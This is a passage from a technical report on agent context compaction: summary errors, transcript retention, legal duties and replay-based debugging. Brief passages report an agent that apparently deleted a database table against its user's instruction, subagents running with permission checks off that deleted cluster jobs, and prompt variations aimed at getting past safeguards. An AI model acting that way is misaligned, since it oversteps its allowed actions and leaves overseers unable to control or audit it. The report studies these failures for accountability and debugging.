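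Such an interpretation is usually right. Min and Chen report that 90.6% of the unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of the supported ones. An entry can quote a real tool output and still be wrong about what it shows, so an entry's source is a weak predictor of its accuracy.

### Checking entries against the history

Min and Chen's remedy, source-judged compaction, removes the unsupported entries before the agent sees them:

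1. The model writes its summary in the usual way, as short entries under headings.
2. The software splits the summary into entries and retrieves passages related to them from the tool outputs that the compaction is about to remove.
3. A separate judge model called Jev receives all the entries, the retrieved passages and the previous summary. For each entry, it returns the probability that the entry contains information from a tool output or from the previous summary.
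4. The software deletes the entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the others exactly as written. The agent continues from this shorter summary, and the next compaction builds on it.

Min and Chen tested the method on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email. They mainly measured the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs.

| Tasks solved in all three runs | Full history | Ordinary summary | Entries pruned by Jev | Entries pruned by the summarising model |
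|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% | 60.0% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 70.5% |

With Jev as the judge, the agent solved more tasks reliably in all four settings, with gains of 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The smallest gain was two tasks out of 95, which could easily be chance, and the largest was 15 out of 168. The judge cost less than a fifth of a cent per task. Letting the summarising model check its own entries worked well in one setting and did harm in the other three. When Min and Chen sent the summarising model the same requests five times, it changed its verdict on 8.6% of the entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

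Deleting entries helps even though about nine in ten of them are correct, probably because the agent still has the user's instruction. Without the entry about leaving out meditation, the agent went back to the user's own words and changed the log correctly in all three runs.

That advantage depends on the original words staying in the context, as they did in these tests, where the whole task was a single instruction. Min and Chen say that in a conversation with several messages, the user's earlier messages would have to count as sources, which they have not tested. If the user in the migration added the rule about the old table at step 200, the filter as tested could delete an accurate note of the rule and leave the agent with nothing to reread. Even in the tests, deletion sometimes hurt. In one AppWorld task, the filter removed a useful note that restricted a text message to newly registered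 recipients, and MiniMax-M3 then failed two of three runs.

### Why the error is silent

Unlike most program failures, a false summary produces no error message, and the agent carries on working sensibly from a false premise. Chen, Pan and colleagues explain that the summary replaces the history before the agent acts, so each later step is consistent with the summary, including its mistakes. The agent's behaviour therefore cannot serve as an independent check on the summary.

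Their system avoids this by delaying the replacement. While one model call writes the summary, the agent takes a few more steps with its full history. A judge then checks whether the summary would have supported both the direction of those steps and the specific facts the agent used in them. If not, the system repairs the summary before the agent has to rely on it. With two fairly small models, this raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction.

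The experiment also found that when summary errors affected the agent's behaviour, they usually did so almost immediately after compaction. In web searches, 97% of these errors took effect at the next step. In coding tasks, 60% did so at the next step and 88% within three. But without a second run on the full history, there is nothing to compare the compacted run with.

Few products check their summaries. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found that of the agents it examined, only Gemini CLI validated its own compaction, which took one extra model call each time.

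A reader can catch some false statements in a summary without the conversation history. In Tamba's case, anyone who opened the output file would have found the eleven errors. But an output file can't show whether the user gave permission, what condition the user attached to it, or whether "gold rush" came from the question or from the agent. Only the original messages can show that, and if the harness has discarded them, the best remaining evidence is a summary that may be wrong.

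### How repeated compaction compounds the problem

A false statement can pass from one summary to the next. If summary 1 in the migration wrongly states that the row counts matched, the model that writes summary 2 can't check the claim, because the steps that would contradict it are no longer in its context.

Source-judged compaction has the same weakness. The judge accepts the previous summary as a source, so a false entry that passes once counts as supported at the next compaction. Checking against the complete record would avoid this, but the harness would have to keep that record and search all of it.

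Min and Chen's data suggest that mistaken plans tend to fade. Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. However, the model added new ones at every compaction, so the number per summary stayed close to four. False statements about past events may well last longer, though Min and Chen did not measure this. An agent drops a to-do item once it is done, but has no similar reason to drop a claim that the row counts matched. A false entry can also have effects that remain after it disappears, for example if it led the agent to delete a table.

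A long run also has more opportunities for error. Among Codex sessions in the SyFI TraceLab data that were compacted at least once, about one in ten were compacted seven or more times, and about one in a hundred 37 or more times.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

Nobody has published an error rate for compaction summaries in ordinary use, but the benchmark studies allow rough estimates for their own conditions. CompAct-Bench found that 5.6% of about 28 necessary items were distorted, or between one and two per summary. Min and Chen's summaries had about 40 entries each, and 8 to 9% of the entries they checked were wrong. If that rate applied to all their summaries, they would average about three errors each, though many were probably harmless.

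Real sessions could go better or worse than the benchmarks, which forced compaction on short histories. In Min and Chen's tests with summaries, the working context peaked at between 4,000 and 10,000 tokens on average, while Anthropic's service compacts at 150,000 by default. Compressing 150,000 tokens into a few thousand discards far more, which might produce more errors. But many people use stronger models than those in some of these tests, and developers at the keyboard can correct mistakes they see.

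The available data from real sessions do not show how often compaction summaries contain false statements. TraceLab's data show when a compaction probably happened, but not whether the summary was accurate. Salle and colleagues compared summaries with the original messages in 44 real sessions, but they counted missing instructions and did not look for false statements. The same method would also work for false statements if someone had kept both the summaries and the full history they replaced.

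## Where the complete record is kept, and when it is deleted

Whether anyone still has the history that a summary replaced depends mostly on the harness, the software that ran the agent. Some harnesses write every step to a file, others leave that to the developer, and most delete what they store after a set time. The model provider may have a second copy with its own deletion date. Local files exist mainly to let a user resume a session, and providers keep their copies largely to detect misuse, rather than to settle disputes about what an agent did.

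### Storage and deletion in four systems

| | Who holds the history | What deletes it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The user, in unencrypted files | Age, after 30 days |
| OpenAI's API | The developer, if the harness saves it | Whatever the developer decides |
| Inspect | Whoever runs the test | Nothing automatic |
| OpenClaw | Whoever hosts the agent, in a database | Age for background runs, and a disk budget of 10 gigabytes |

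Claude Code's session file keeps its earlier entries after a compaction. According to Anthropic, the file records everything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text, but the model's reasoning is encrypted. The main agent can start subagents for parts of a job, and each subagent's work is recorded in its own file. Glama's *Claude Code Data Sources* explains how an identifier links that file to the main session. If a subagent had deleted the old table in the migration, the main file would show only the subagent's task and its report.

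By default, Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days. Users can shorten the period to one day or lengthen it, and an employer can fix it for all its staff. Since version 2.1.248, Claude Code has kept the transcripts of sessions that a user started or last continued in Anthropic's desktop app, whatever their age, unless someone sets a separate limit. It also pauses deletion when it can't safely work out the period, for example because a settings file is damaged.

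Users can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts, or delete everything it has stored about a project with a single command. These are sensible privacy controls, but they let a person whose instructions are in dispute delete the evidence of those instructions. Only the operating system's file permissions protect the files, so an agent running under the user's login could normally alter them too.

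With OpenAI's API, the developer's harness has to save the history. When the service compacts the context, it returns an encrypted item like the one Codex uses, which OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable." The developer may keep the older messages, but OpenAI suggests dropping everything before the latest compaction item to make requests faster. Its sample code holds the conversation in a variable and never writes it to disk, so the history disappears when the program ends.

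Saving every message therefore doesn't show which of the user's instructions the agent still had after the boundary. The summaries from Anthropic's API are readable, so a developer can keep them alongside the messages they replaced. With OpenAI's item, a developer could send it back to the model and ask what the user had written about the old table. An example in OpenAI's documentation does something similar: it compacts a request to plan a trip to Kyoto, then asks which city the trip is to. But the reply would be the model's own account of what it remembers, and could be wrong in all the ways a summary can.

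The complete record can also contain text that the model no longer had. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that removes old tool results on the server before the prompt reaches the model, though they remain in the developer's copy. An investigator reading that copy could wrongly conclude that the agent ignored a warning that had already been removed from its context.

Inspect keeps the full history and has the fewest gaps, but the setting UK AISI recommends for most uses relies on the provider's own compaction where it exists. With an OpenAI model, the log would contain every message but only an encrypted version of what replaced them, so a tester who wants to read the summaries should choose Inspect's summarising method. Keeping everything is easier for a testing framework than for a product, because tests seldom involve real customers' data and researchers run them to study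 the results.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people host themselves and talk to through chat apps. Its 30-day limit affects some sessions much more than others. OpenClaw archives the full text of an ordinary conversation, but it treats the sessions of subagents and other background activity as disposable and can delete them. Scheduled jobs that run in their own session have a 24-hour limit. For accountability, records of scheduled jobs should probably be kept longer than records of conversations, because nobody is likely to have been watching the jobs run.

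The disk budget matters less for text. At about four characters per token, the whole migration would take up roughly 5 megabytes, so 10 gigabytes would hold about 2,000 such runs, or fewer with images and search indexes. When an agent exceeds the budget, OpenClaw starts by reclaiming free database space and deleting the oldest copies of conversations that users have reset or deleted. OpenClaw saves a compressed copy of a conversation before deleting it, and by default these copies have no age limit.

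### The provider's copy and zero data retention

Each model call usually contains the whole working context, so a provider that stores the inputs and outputs of these calls has, for a while, a very good record of what the model read before and after each compaction.

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps business customers' Claude Code data for 30 days. It also keeps individuals' data for 30 days, or for five years if they allow Anthropic to train models on it. It keeps transcripts that users send as feedback for five years.

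OpenAI keeps API logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. Its main interface for building agents stores each response for at least 30 days by default, so that a later request can continue from it. Some other interfaces, including one for saved conversations, keep data until the customer deletes it.

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this to approved business customers. OpenAI's version does not store responses even when a customer requests it, and its server-side compaction retains no data.

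The arrangement covers less than its name suggests. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it applies only to certain interfaces, and Anthropic keeps files that customers upload for reuse until the customers delete them. OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. If the agent sends data to an outside tool, the tool's owner decides how long to keep it.

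Zero data retention applies only to the provider. Under it, Anthropic does not retain prompts and responses from Claude Code on the enterprise plan, but by default the program still saves plaintext transcripts on each employee's machine. A company could therefore believe it has no transcripts when its laptops hold a month's worth.

### When nothing readable remains

Suppose the agent in the invented migration deleted the old table at step 430, shortly before the third compaction. The company might notice two days later, or 45 days later, when a quarterly report fails.

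| How the agent ran | Left after 2 days | Left after 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a business account, default settings | Session file and Anthropic's copy | Neither |
| Claude Code with zero data retention | Session file | Nothing |
| OpenAI's API with default storage, harness saves nothing | Responses stored by OpenAI | Possibly nothing |
| OpenAI's API with zero data retention, harness drops older items | An encrypted item and the last 150 steps, if the harness saved them | The same |
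| OpenClaw, started from a chat | Full conversation | Full conversation, though subagent runs may be gone |

With zero data retention and a harness that drops older items, the readable record of the deletion is gone before the run ends. The user's instruction was in the first message and the deletion command came at step 430, so the third compaction replaced both. The record of the remaining 150 steps covers only what the agent did afterwards. Neither the harness nor OpenAI has a copy of the earlier items, so a longer retention period would not help. The only remaining evidence of the deletion is the old database's log, if it still exists. OpenAI's separate compaction endpoint can return some original messages along with the encrypted item, so the instruction might happen to survive if the harness used that endpoint.

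rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts a similar case at Anthropic, taken from the company's own report. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started subagents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the subagent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this without a record.

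With Claude Code's default settings, the company has a month in which it could answer most of its questions from the session file. That is long enough if people notice the damage quickly, but missing data often go unnoticed until somebody needs them, which for annual accounts could take most of a year.

### Anthropic's 2026 retention decision

The main public dispute about retention in 2026 was over the provider's copy. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar capability, on every platform that offers them. The change affected only organisations with zero data retention.

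Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the policy by citing attacks that can be detected only by looking across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company expected the decision to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

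OpenAI did not follow, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a limited signal, such as the category and severity of a problem. One risk that OpenAI says may show up only over several interactions is an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop.

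In September, Anthropic announced a comparable system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Many customers in regulated industries had struggled to use models with data retention. If a new company held their data, they had to notify their own customers and change contracts, and some had strict rules about who could see legally privileged material or drug-safety reports. Under the new system, a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own keys, and its own staff review whatever the automated checks flag. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default in late November, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers until the new system is ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is therefore only partly right to treat the change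 as a reversal under pressure from business customers.

The new system may be better for accountability than either earlier arrangement. Under zero data retention, customers had to make their own record, and under the June policy, Anthropic held one for its own safety work. In the September announcement, the payments company Stripe mentions retaining conversation logs in its own cloud environment. If those logs are verbatim, a company could use them to investigate its own agents. But Anthropic's checks examine only a rolling window of recent traffic, so a customer that wants to keep the logs for longer would have to arrange that itself.

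### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rules on logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Other law, particularly data protection law, can override that minimum.

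These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and Cooley, a US law firm, says it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. According to Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those in education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms the 2027 date.

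Most agents will fall outside the rules even then. Annex III covers uses such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Moving customer records between databases isn't on the list, even if the agent deletes them all by mistake, because the Act generally classifies systems by their intended use rather than by how much damage they could do.

On its face, the EU AI Act does not require a high-risk system to keep a full transcript. Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring it in use. It does not mention prompts, model outputs or tool results. The Act's only detailed list of what to log applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the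 people who verified the result.

By analogy, a company might argue that an agent that screens job applicants needs only a log of times, applicants, tool calls and decisions. Such a log could show whom the agent rejected and when, but not the recruiter's exact instruction or the summary the agent was relying on. Article 12 could also be read more strictly, because it requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and it may be impossible to trace an agent's decision without the text that was in its context. No court has had to choose between these readings, since the duties don't yet apply.

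Where the duty applies, the usual default retention periods are too short. An organisation that relied on Claude Code's session files would lose them five months early, and OpenClaw would remove a scheduled job's session after a day. Zero data retention at the provider would be compatible with the Act as long as the deployer kept its own logs.

Sector rules usually apply to a type of record, whoever creates it. The US securities regulator's Rule 17a-4, for example, requires brokers to keep business communications for at least three years. An email that an agent sends to a client would probably count, but it's much less clear that the rule covers the tool results the agent read before writing it. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warns that complicated multi-step reasoning can make an agent's outcomes hard to trace, and suggests that firms consider how to track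 what agents do and decide. This guidance creates no new retention period.

### The privacy case for keeping less

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, allows organisations to process only the personal data that a purpose needs, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The possibility that something will go wrong is therefore a weak reason for keeping a record of every run indefinitely.

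An agent's transcript may contain far more personal data than the people using it realise. In the migration, any customer record that the agent printed while checking its work is now in the session file. The company's database probably restricts who can read these records, but the session file is a text file on someone's laptop. The customers never chose to use an agent. If one of them asks the company to erase her data, which is often her right under the GDPR, the company has to search its transcripts as well as its database. Few erasure procedures are likely to cover a developer's home folder.

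Transcripts can also contain secrets. If a tool reads a password file or a command prints an access key, Claude Code writes the passwords or key to the session file. Running Claude Code's memory-diagnosis command creates another file with the full conversation and any credentials the program was using. Neither the 30-day clean-up nor the purge command removes this file. Someone who steals a few weeks of transcripts may find working keys to several other systems.

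Other people can also demand a stored record. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because news organisations wanted evidence for their copyright case. The order covered chats that users had deleted and applied to new conversations until that September. OpenAI had no logs to preserve for customers with zero data retention.

A complete record of an agent's work also captures every instruction, mistake and change of mind from the employee who directs it. An employer could use it to evaluate staff. Employees who expect that may switch to a tool that nobody logs, which would leave investigators with even less evidence.

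These are good reasons not to keep everything forever, but they don't show that 30 days, or none at all, is the right period. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with it. They must report many data breaches within 72 hours, including, where possible, the number and kinds of people affected. If an agent sends customer records to the wrong address, the company needs a log to work out whose records they were. The right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims.

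### Redaction, restricted access and holds

Redaction removes the most dangerous text before anyone stores or shares the record. When a user agrees to send Anthropic a session after a satisfaction survey, Claude Code removes text that matches known patterns for access keys and tokens before the upload, but sends source code and file contents unchanged. Pattern matching works well for keys because many have a fixed format, but it's much worse at recognising a name or a medical detail in ordinary prose.

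Redaction can also destroy evidence. If the software blanks out every customer number, the record no longer shows which customers the agent's mistake affected. Replacing each number with a consistent code would let an investigator see that steps 212 and 430 concerned the same customer. A thief without the key that links codes to people would learn much less than from the original numbers. The GDPR treats such data as personal if someone holds the key, so its storage limits would still apply.

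Restricting who can read the record leaves the evidence intact. For the data it retains from its most capable models, Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read conversations, for example after an automated system flags something. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter, and eligible customers can add their own encryption keys. These controls protect the people whose data are in the record, but everyone else has to trust the record's holder. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, complained in a letter to Anthropic that no outsider could evaluate one of the company's assurances while it withheld the logs.

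A company can also match the retention period to the risk of the work. An administrator knows at the start whether an agent can write to a live database or only read public web pages, and could keep the record for six months in the first case and a week in the second. Permissions are a better guide than the task description because nobody knows in advance which run will go wrong, and the migration would have looked routine. It would also make sense to keep the user's instructions and the agent's commands, which are short, for longer than the tool results, which are bulky and hold most of the personal data. Once the tool results were deleted, though, the company could no longer tell exactly what the agent had read.

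A hold suspends deletion once something has gone wrong. Anthropic keeps data past 30 days when a safety investigation or the law requires it. In OpenClaw, a user can manually archive a session to protect it from automatic clean-up. A Claude Code user can lengthen the retention period or copy the files.

A hold works only if someone notices the problem before the records are deleted. A company that discovers the missing table on day 2 can save the session file in a minute, but by day 45 it is too late. The company also needs to save more than the main file, because subagents have their own files, the old database's log may be kept only briefly, and Claude Code puts the agent's drafts and helper scripts in a temporary folder that the operating system may clear when the machine restarts.

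## Using the complete record to debug an agent

To fix an agent, a developer needs to know everything that happened in the run and what was in the model's input at the step where it went wrong. In the invented migration example, the session file would show the user's instruction in the first message and the deletion at step 430, as if the agent had disobeyed. Only the input to step 430 shows whether the model still had the instruction.

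Debugging an agent takes more than a readable conversation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an agent that requests a support ticket. The ticket service creates it, but the agent's program crashes before saving the reply, so the transcript may show an unanswered request or nothing at all. The book recommends separate entries for when a command is sent, when it takes effect on the outside system and when its result is saved.

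### Rebuilding the model's input

The model's input at step t has three parts:

input(t) = F + S(k) + m(b+1) + m(b+2) + … + m(t−1)

F is the fixed system prompt and tool definitions, S(k) is the latest summary, b is the last step that this summary replaced, and m(i) is the text that step i added. The plus signs mean "followed by". Before the first compaction there is no summary, and the messages start with the user's request. For step 430 of the migration, the latest summary is the second and b is 300. The input is therefore F, the 3,000-token summary and the text of the 129 steps from 301 to 429, about 261,000 tokens in total.

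A developer can't regenerate a lost summary from the messages, because running the summariser again would probably produce different wording.

To rebuild an input, the developer therefore needs:

- the system prompt and tool definitions, with a new version whenever either changes;
- the exact model version and its settings, such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies;
- the text of every summary, and the prompt that requested it;
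- the position of every boundary, including which recent messages the harness kept;
- anything else the harness added or removed, such as reloaded project files or deleted tool results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions may come from the benchmark, the harness and the model provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

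Claude Code's session files, for example, have gaps. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation of an open-source monitoring project, reports measurements from about 3,000 files on one developer's machine. In the versions it covers up to 2.1.251, the files contained neither the system prompt nor the tool definitions. The tool list can grow from 96 to 116 between one turn and the next, so a copy saved at the start would soon be out of date. Files from version 2.1.259 onwards, at least those from the code-editor extension, include both. The exact request still can't be rebuilt from them, because the order of some text the harness inserts depends on settings it doesn't record.

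Saving every request would avoid the reconstruction, and Claude Code has an option to do so. But the migration's 92 million tokens of requests would take about 370 megabytes, compared with about 5 megabytes for the messages alone.

### Tracing the lost instruction

With those items saved, the developer can investigate the deletion.

1. **Find the first wrong step.** This is the earliest step whose correction alone would have changed the outcome, and it may come well before the visible damage. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, suggest reading about five turns on either side of a suspicious moment. Suppose steps 425 to 429 show matching row counts and no message from the user. The deletion at step 430 is then the first wrong step.
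2. **Rebuild its input** from the fixed part, summary 2 and steps 301 to 429.
3. **Look for the instruction in that input.** If it is there in clear words, its loss can't explain the deletion, and the developer should look at the model, the system prompt or whatever the agent had just read. Suppose instead that summary 2 says "drop the old table once row counts match".
4. **Find the boundary where it changed.** If summary 1 says "keep the old table until the user confirms", the second compaction caused the change. With many compactions, the developer can check the middle summary first and halve the range each time, since a lost instruction rarely comes back. Six checks are enough for 37 summaries.
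5. **Rerun** with the original wording restored, to test whether the change in the summary mattered.

Step 4 is one of the main uses that *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes for a database designed for agent records. In its example, an agent violates a constraint because a compaction removed the message that set it, and the developer has to reconstruct the earlier context to find out which compaction did so. The database would also keep the original history so that developers can build an alternative summary and replay the run with it. The paper is a design proposal, so it has no results to show how well this would work. It does credibly criticize existing systems, since most logging tools store separate events and developers have to write custom code to reassemble what the model saw.

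### Rerunning from the point of failure

The first four steps show that the instruction changed, but not that the change caused the deletion. The model might have deleted the table anyway. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any such causal claim needs an experiment in which the developer restores the state of the run at the relevant step, changes only the part of the history that supposedly caused the behaviour, and lets the same agent continue.

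The version that requires the least work stops after one decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before a step fixed, edits only the text visible to the model at that step, and compares repeated samples from the original and edited versions. The paper avoids rerunning whole tasks because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. In the migration, the developer would send the rebuilt input for step 430 to the model many times, then do the same with the user's original sentence put back. This test needs no database because the developer doesn't have to execute the model's replies.

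Putting one sentence back into the summary tests the effect of that sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length is a useful control, because any edit might change the model's behaviour slightly. Restoring the full history would also bring back hundreds of other details, so a better result would show only that something in the summary was wrong. At step 430, the full history would be about 858,000 tokens, which many models can't read in one call.

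One sample with each input proves little because a model can respond differently to identical input. Suppose the model deletes the table in three of five samples with the recorded input and in none of five with the sentence restored. If the sentence made no difference, all three deletions would still occur with the recorded input about 8% of the time. With 12 deletions in 20 samples against none in 20, that chance is about 1 in 44,000. Those 40 samples would use about 10 million input tokens, roughly a ninth of the original run's total.

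A longer rerun lets the agent act, so it needs a copy of the database as it stood at that step. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the state before a step, replaces the agent's action and lets the agent continue to the end. It compares the results with a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same procedure. Without this control, a developer might credit a correction for a success that happened by chance on the second attempt. The rerun should also create a new branch beside the original run, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends, because overwriting the original events would destroy the evidence the developer is trying to explain.

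### The TRACE replays

The largest public set of such paired replays comes from *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces TRACE, a method for improving compaction prompts. Min and colleagues ran an agent on AppWorld's simulated apps and collected 590 compaction boundaries. At each boundary they rebuilt the state of the apps and let the agent take up to five actions, in some runs with the context from before compaction and in others with the new summary and the last turn. They ran each version three or five times, for 4,640 runs in all.

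Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) reanalysed these runs in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, counting actions that failed with an error or repeated an earlier call. At 344 of the 590 boundaries (58%), the agent took more such actions among its first three with the summary than without it. The average increase was 0.35 actions.

One of their examples shows what a developer can learn by comparing runs that continue from the full history with runs that continue from the summary. The agent had been reading payment requests in a simulated Venmo account when the compaction happened. With the full history, all five runs asked for the next page, found it empty and carried on from the requests they already had. With the summary, all five also asked for the next page, but four then tried to use program variables that the summary described and that no longer existed, got an error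 and fetched the first page again. The summary had preserved the facts of the task but led the agent to treat those variables as still available.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then tested whether the agent's behaviour before a compaction could predict the harm. Their best model scored 0.66 on AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen harmful compaction above a harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. Using the model to skip the fifth of compactions it rated riskiest would have avoided about 25% of the harmful ones, compared with 20% from skipping a fifth at random. A developer therefore can't identify the compaction to blame from the agent's earlier behaviour alone, at least with the information that TRACE published.

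Run-to-run variation explains part of this weak result. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp split the replays of each boundary into two halves, the effect in one half predicted whether the other half showed harm with an AUROC of only 0.72, so some of the 344 boundaries probably looked harmful or harmless only by chance.

The comparison also misses some kinds of harm. The "before" context contains the full history only for the 275 first compactions. For the other 315, it already starts with the previous summary, so an instruction lost at the first compaction would be missing from both contexts at the second. Min and colleagues acknowledge that counting failed and repeated actions may miss silent damage. The migration's deletion would not have been counted, since the command worked and the agent ran it once.

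Paired replay can still improve summaries. Min and colleagues used it to choose better and worse summaries at 12 boundaries, then had a model revise the summarising prompt using those examples. On test tasks with a very small context of 4,096 tokens, the success rate rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% without compaction.

### Failures that compaction did not cause

A developer who knows that summaries lose instructions can easily blame compaction for any failure that follows it. A second study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives the best estimate of how often that would be wrong. It replayed 197 compaction boundaries nine times on each side, this time until the agent finished the task.

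| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 15 | 67 |
| Compactions | 67 | 130 |
| Compactions that lowered the success rate | 20 (30%) | 27 (21%) |
| Runs with at least one such compaction | 12 (80%) | 22 (33%) |

In the failed runs, 43 compactions made no difference and four helped. A developer who blamed a randomly chosen compaction from a failed run would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The last row makes compaction look more suspicious, but failed runs also had more than twice as many compactions each, which gave them more chances to include a harmful one.

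Some of the 47 harmful compactions probably looked harmful only by chance. If the agent's true success rate were 80% with or without the summary, the nine runs with the summary would still do worse about 38% of the time. The 11 compactions that lowered success by more than half are much harder to attribute to luck, since a gap that large would appear less than 2% of the time if the summary had no effect.

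### Restoring the same state

A replay is informative only if the restored run matches the original. TRACE rebuilt each state by rerunning the recorded commands, but according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, nobody measured whether the rebuilt states matched the originals.

An experiment by Pakhomov and Nijkamp shows how a mismatch can go unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each one and continued with a fixed set of rules instead of a model. The restored run diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states with a 5% failure rate, and in 20 with a 20% rate. Yet five restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another. The runs diverged from the originals because the snapshots left out the position in the random number sequence that decided which tools failed. Once the snapshots included it, every restored run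 matched the original. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, so a developer should compare a restored run with the original record.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar problem in AppWorld itself. They re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs and checked whether the printed output, database changes and test results matched the originals. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched, and 68 matched when they reset the random seed before every step. Long runs matched least often. Of the 24 with at least 20 steps, only 4 matched without the resets and 21 with them.

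Most of the mismatches were trivial, such as different expiry times in login tokens. When Liu and Lu ignored printed text, the numbers were 66 and 70. In four runs, however, the database contents differed even though the output and test results matched. AppWorld also kept its list of cancelled login tokens in memory, so a copy of the database would not restore that list. In the migration, a database backup would likewise not restore open connections or temporary tables.

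### When the developer can't read the summary

Steps 3 and 4 of the procedure fail if the summary is encrypted, like the item OpenAI returns. The rerun still works if the harness saved the item, because the developer can send it back with the messages that followed. If the model usually deletes the table with the recorded input but stops doing so once the developer adds the user's sentence, the item probably didn't convey the instruction clearly enough. The developer still wouldn't know whether the instruction was missing from the item or reworded.

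Hidden reasoning leaves a similar gap. SkyWalking found the reasoning text empty in 2,603 of the 2,604 files that had reasoning entries. The developer can test what changes the model's decision but can't read the reasoning behind it.

### Joining the files

All of this assumes that the developer can reconstruct the run, which may take more work than the debugging. A February 2026 post that Claude wrote for the blog of a developer named Jesse, at Jesse's request, explains that Claude Code sometimes continued a conversation in a new file. Of 825 session files, 62 were continuations. No field named the earlier session, but the new file opened with records copied from the old one, which still carried the old session's identifier. The post describes a program that compares the identifier in the file name with the one in the first record. If they differ, the program drops the copied records and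 attaches the rest to the earlier session.

That method depends on the version. In the later versions that SkyWalking measured, resuming a session adds to the same file, and one file had a 27-day gap. A tool that reads both old and new files has to handle both arrangements. The post also advises skipping the summaries, which makes sense for reading the conversation, but a developer needs them to rebuild the model's input.

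SkyWalking documents other traps in the same files:

- The record that marks a compaction has no ordinary link to the message before it. A program that follows those links stops there and misses everything earlier, unless it also reads a second field that holds the connection.
- Claude Code rewrites some records just before a compaction. The later copy often has its tool output blanked out, so a program should keep the first.
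- Messages that the user types while the agent is working have a different record type. About a third of all user messages existed only in that form. If the migration's user had typed "don't drop anything yet" during a long copy, a simple program would miss it.
- Clearing the conversation starts a new file with no pointer to the old one.

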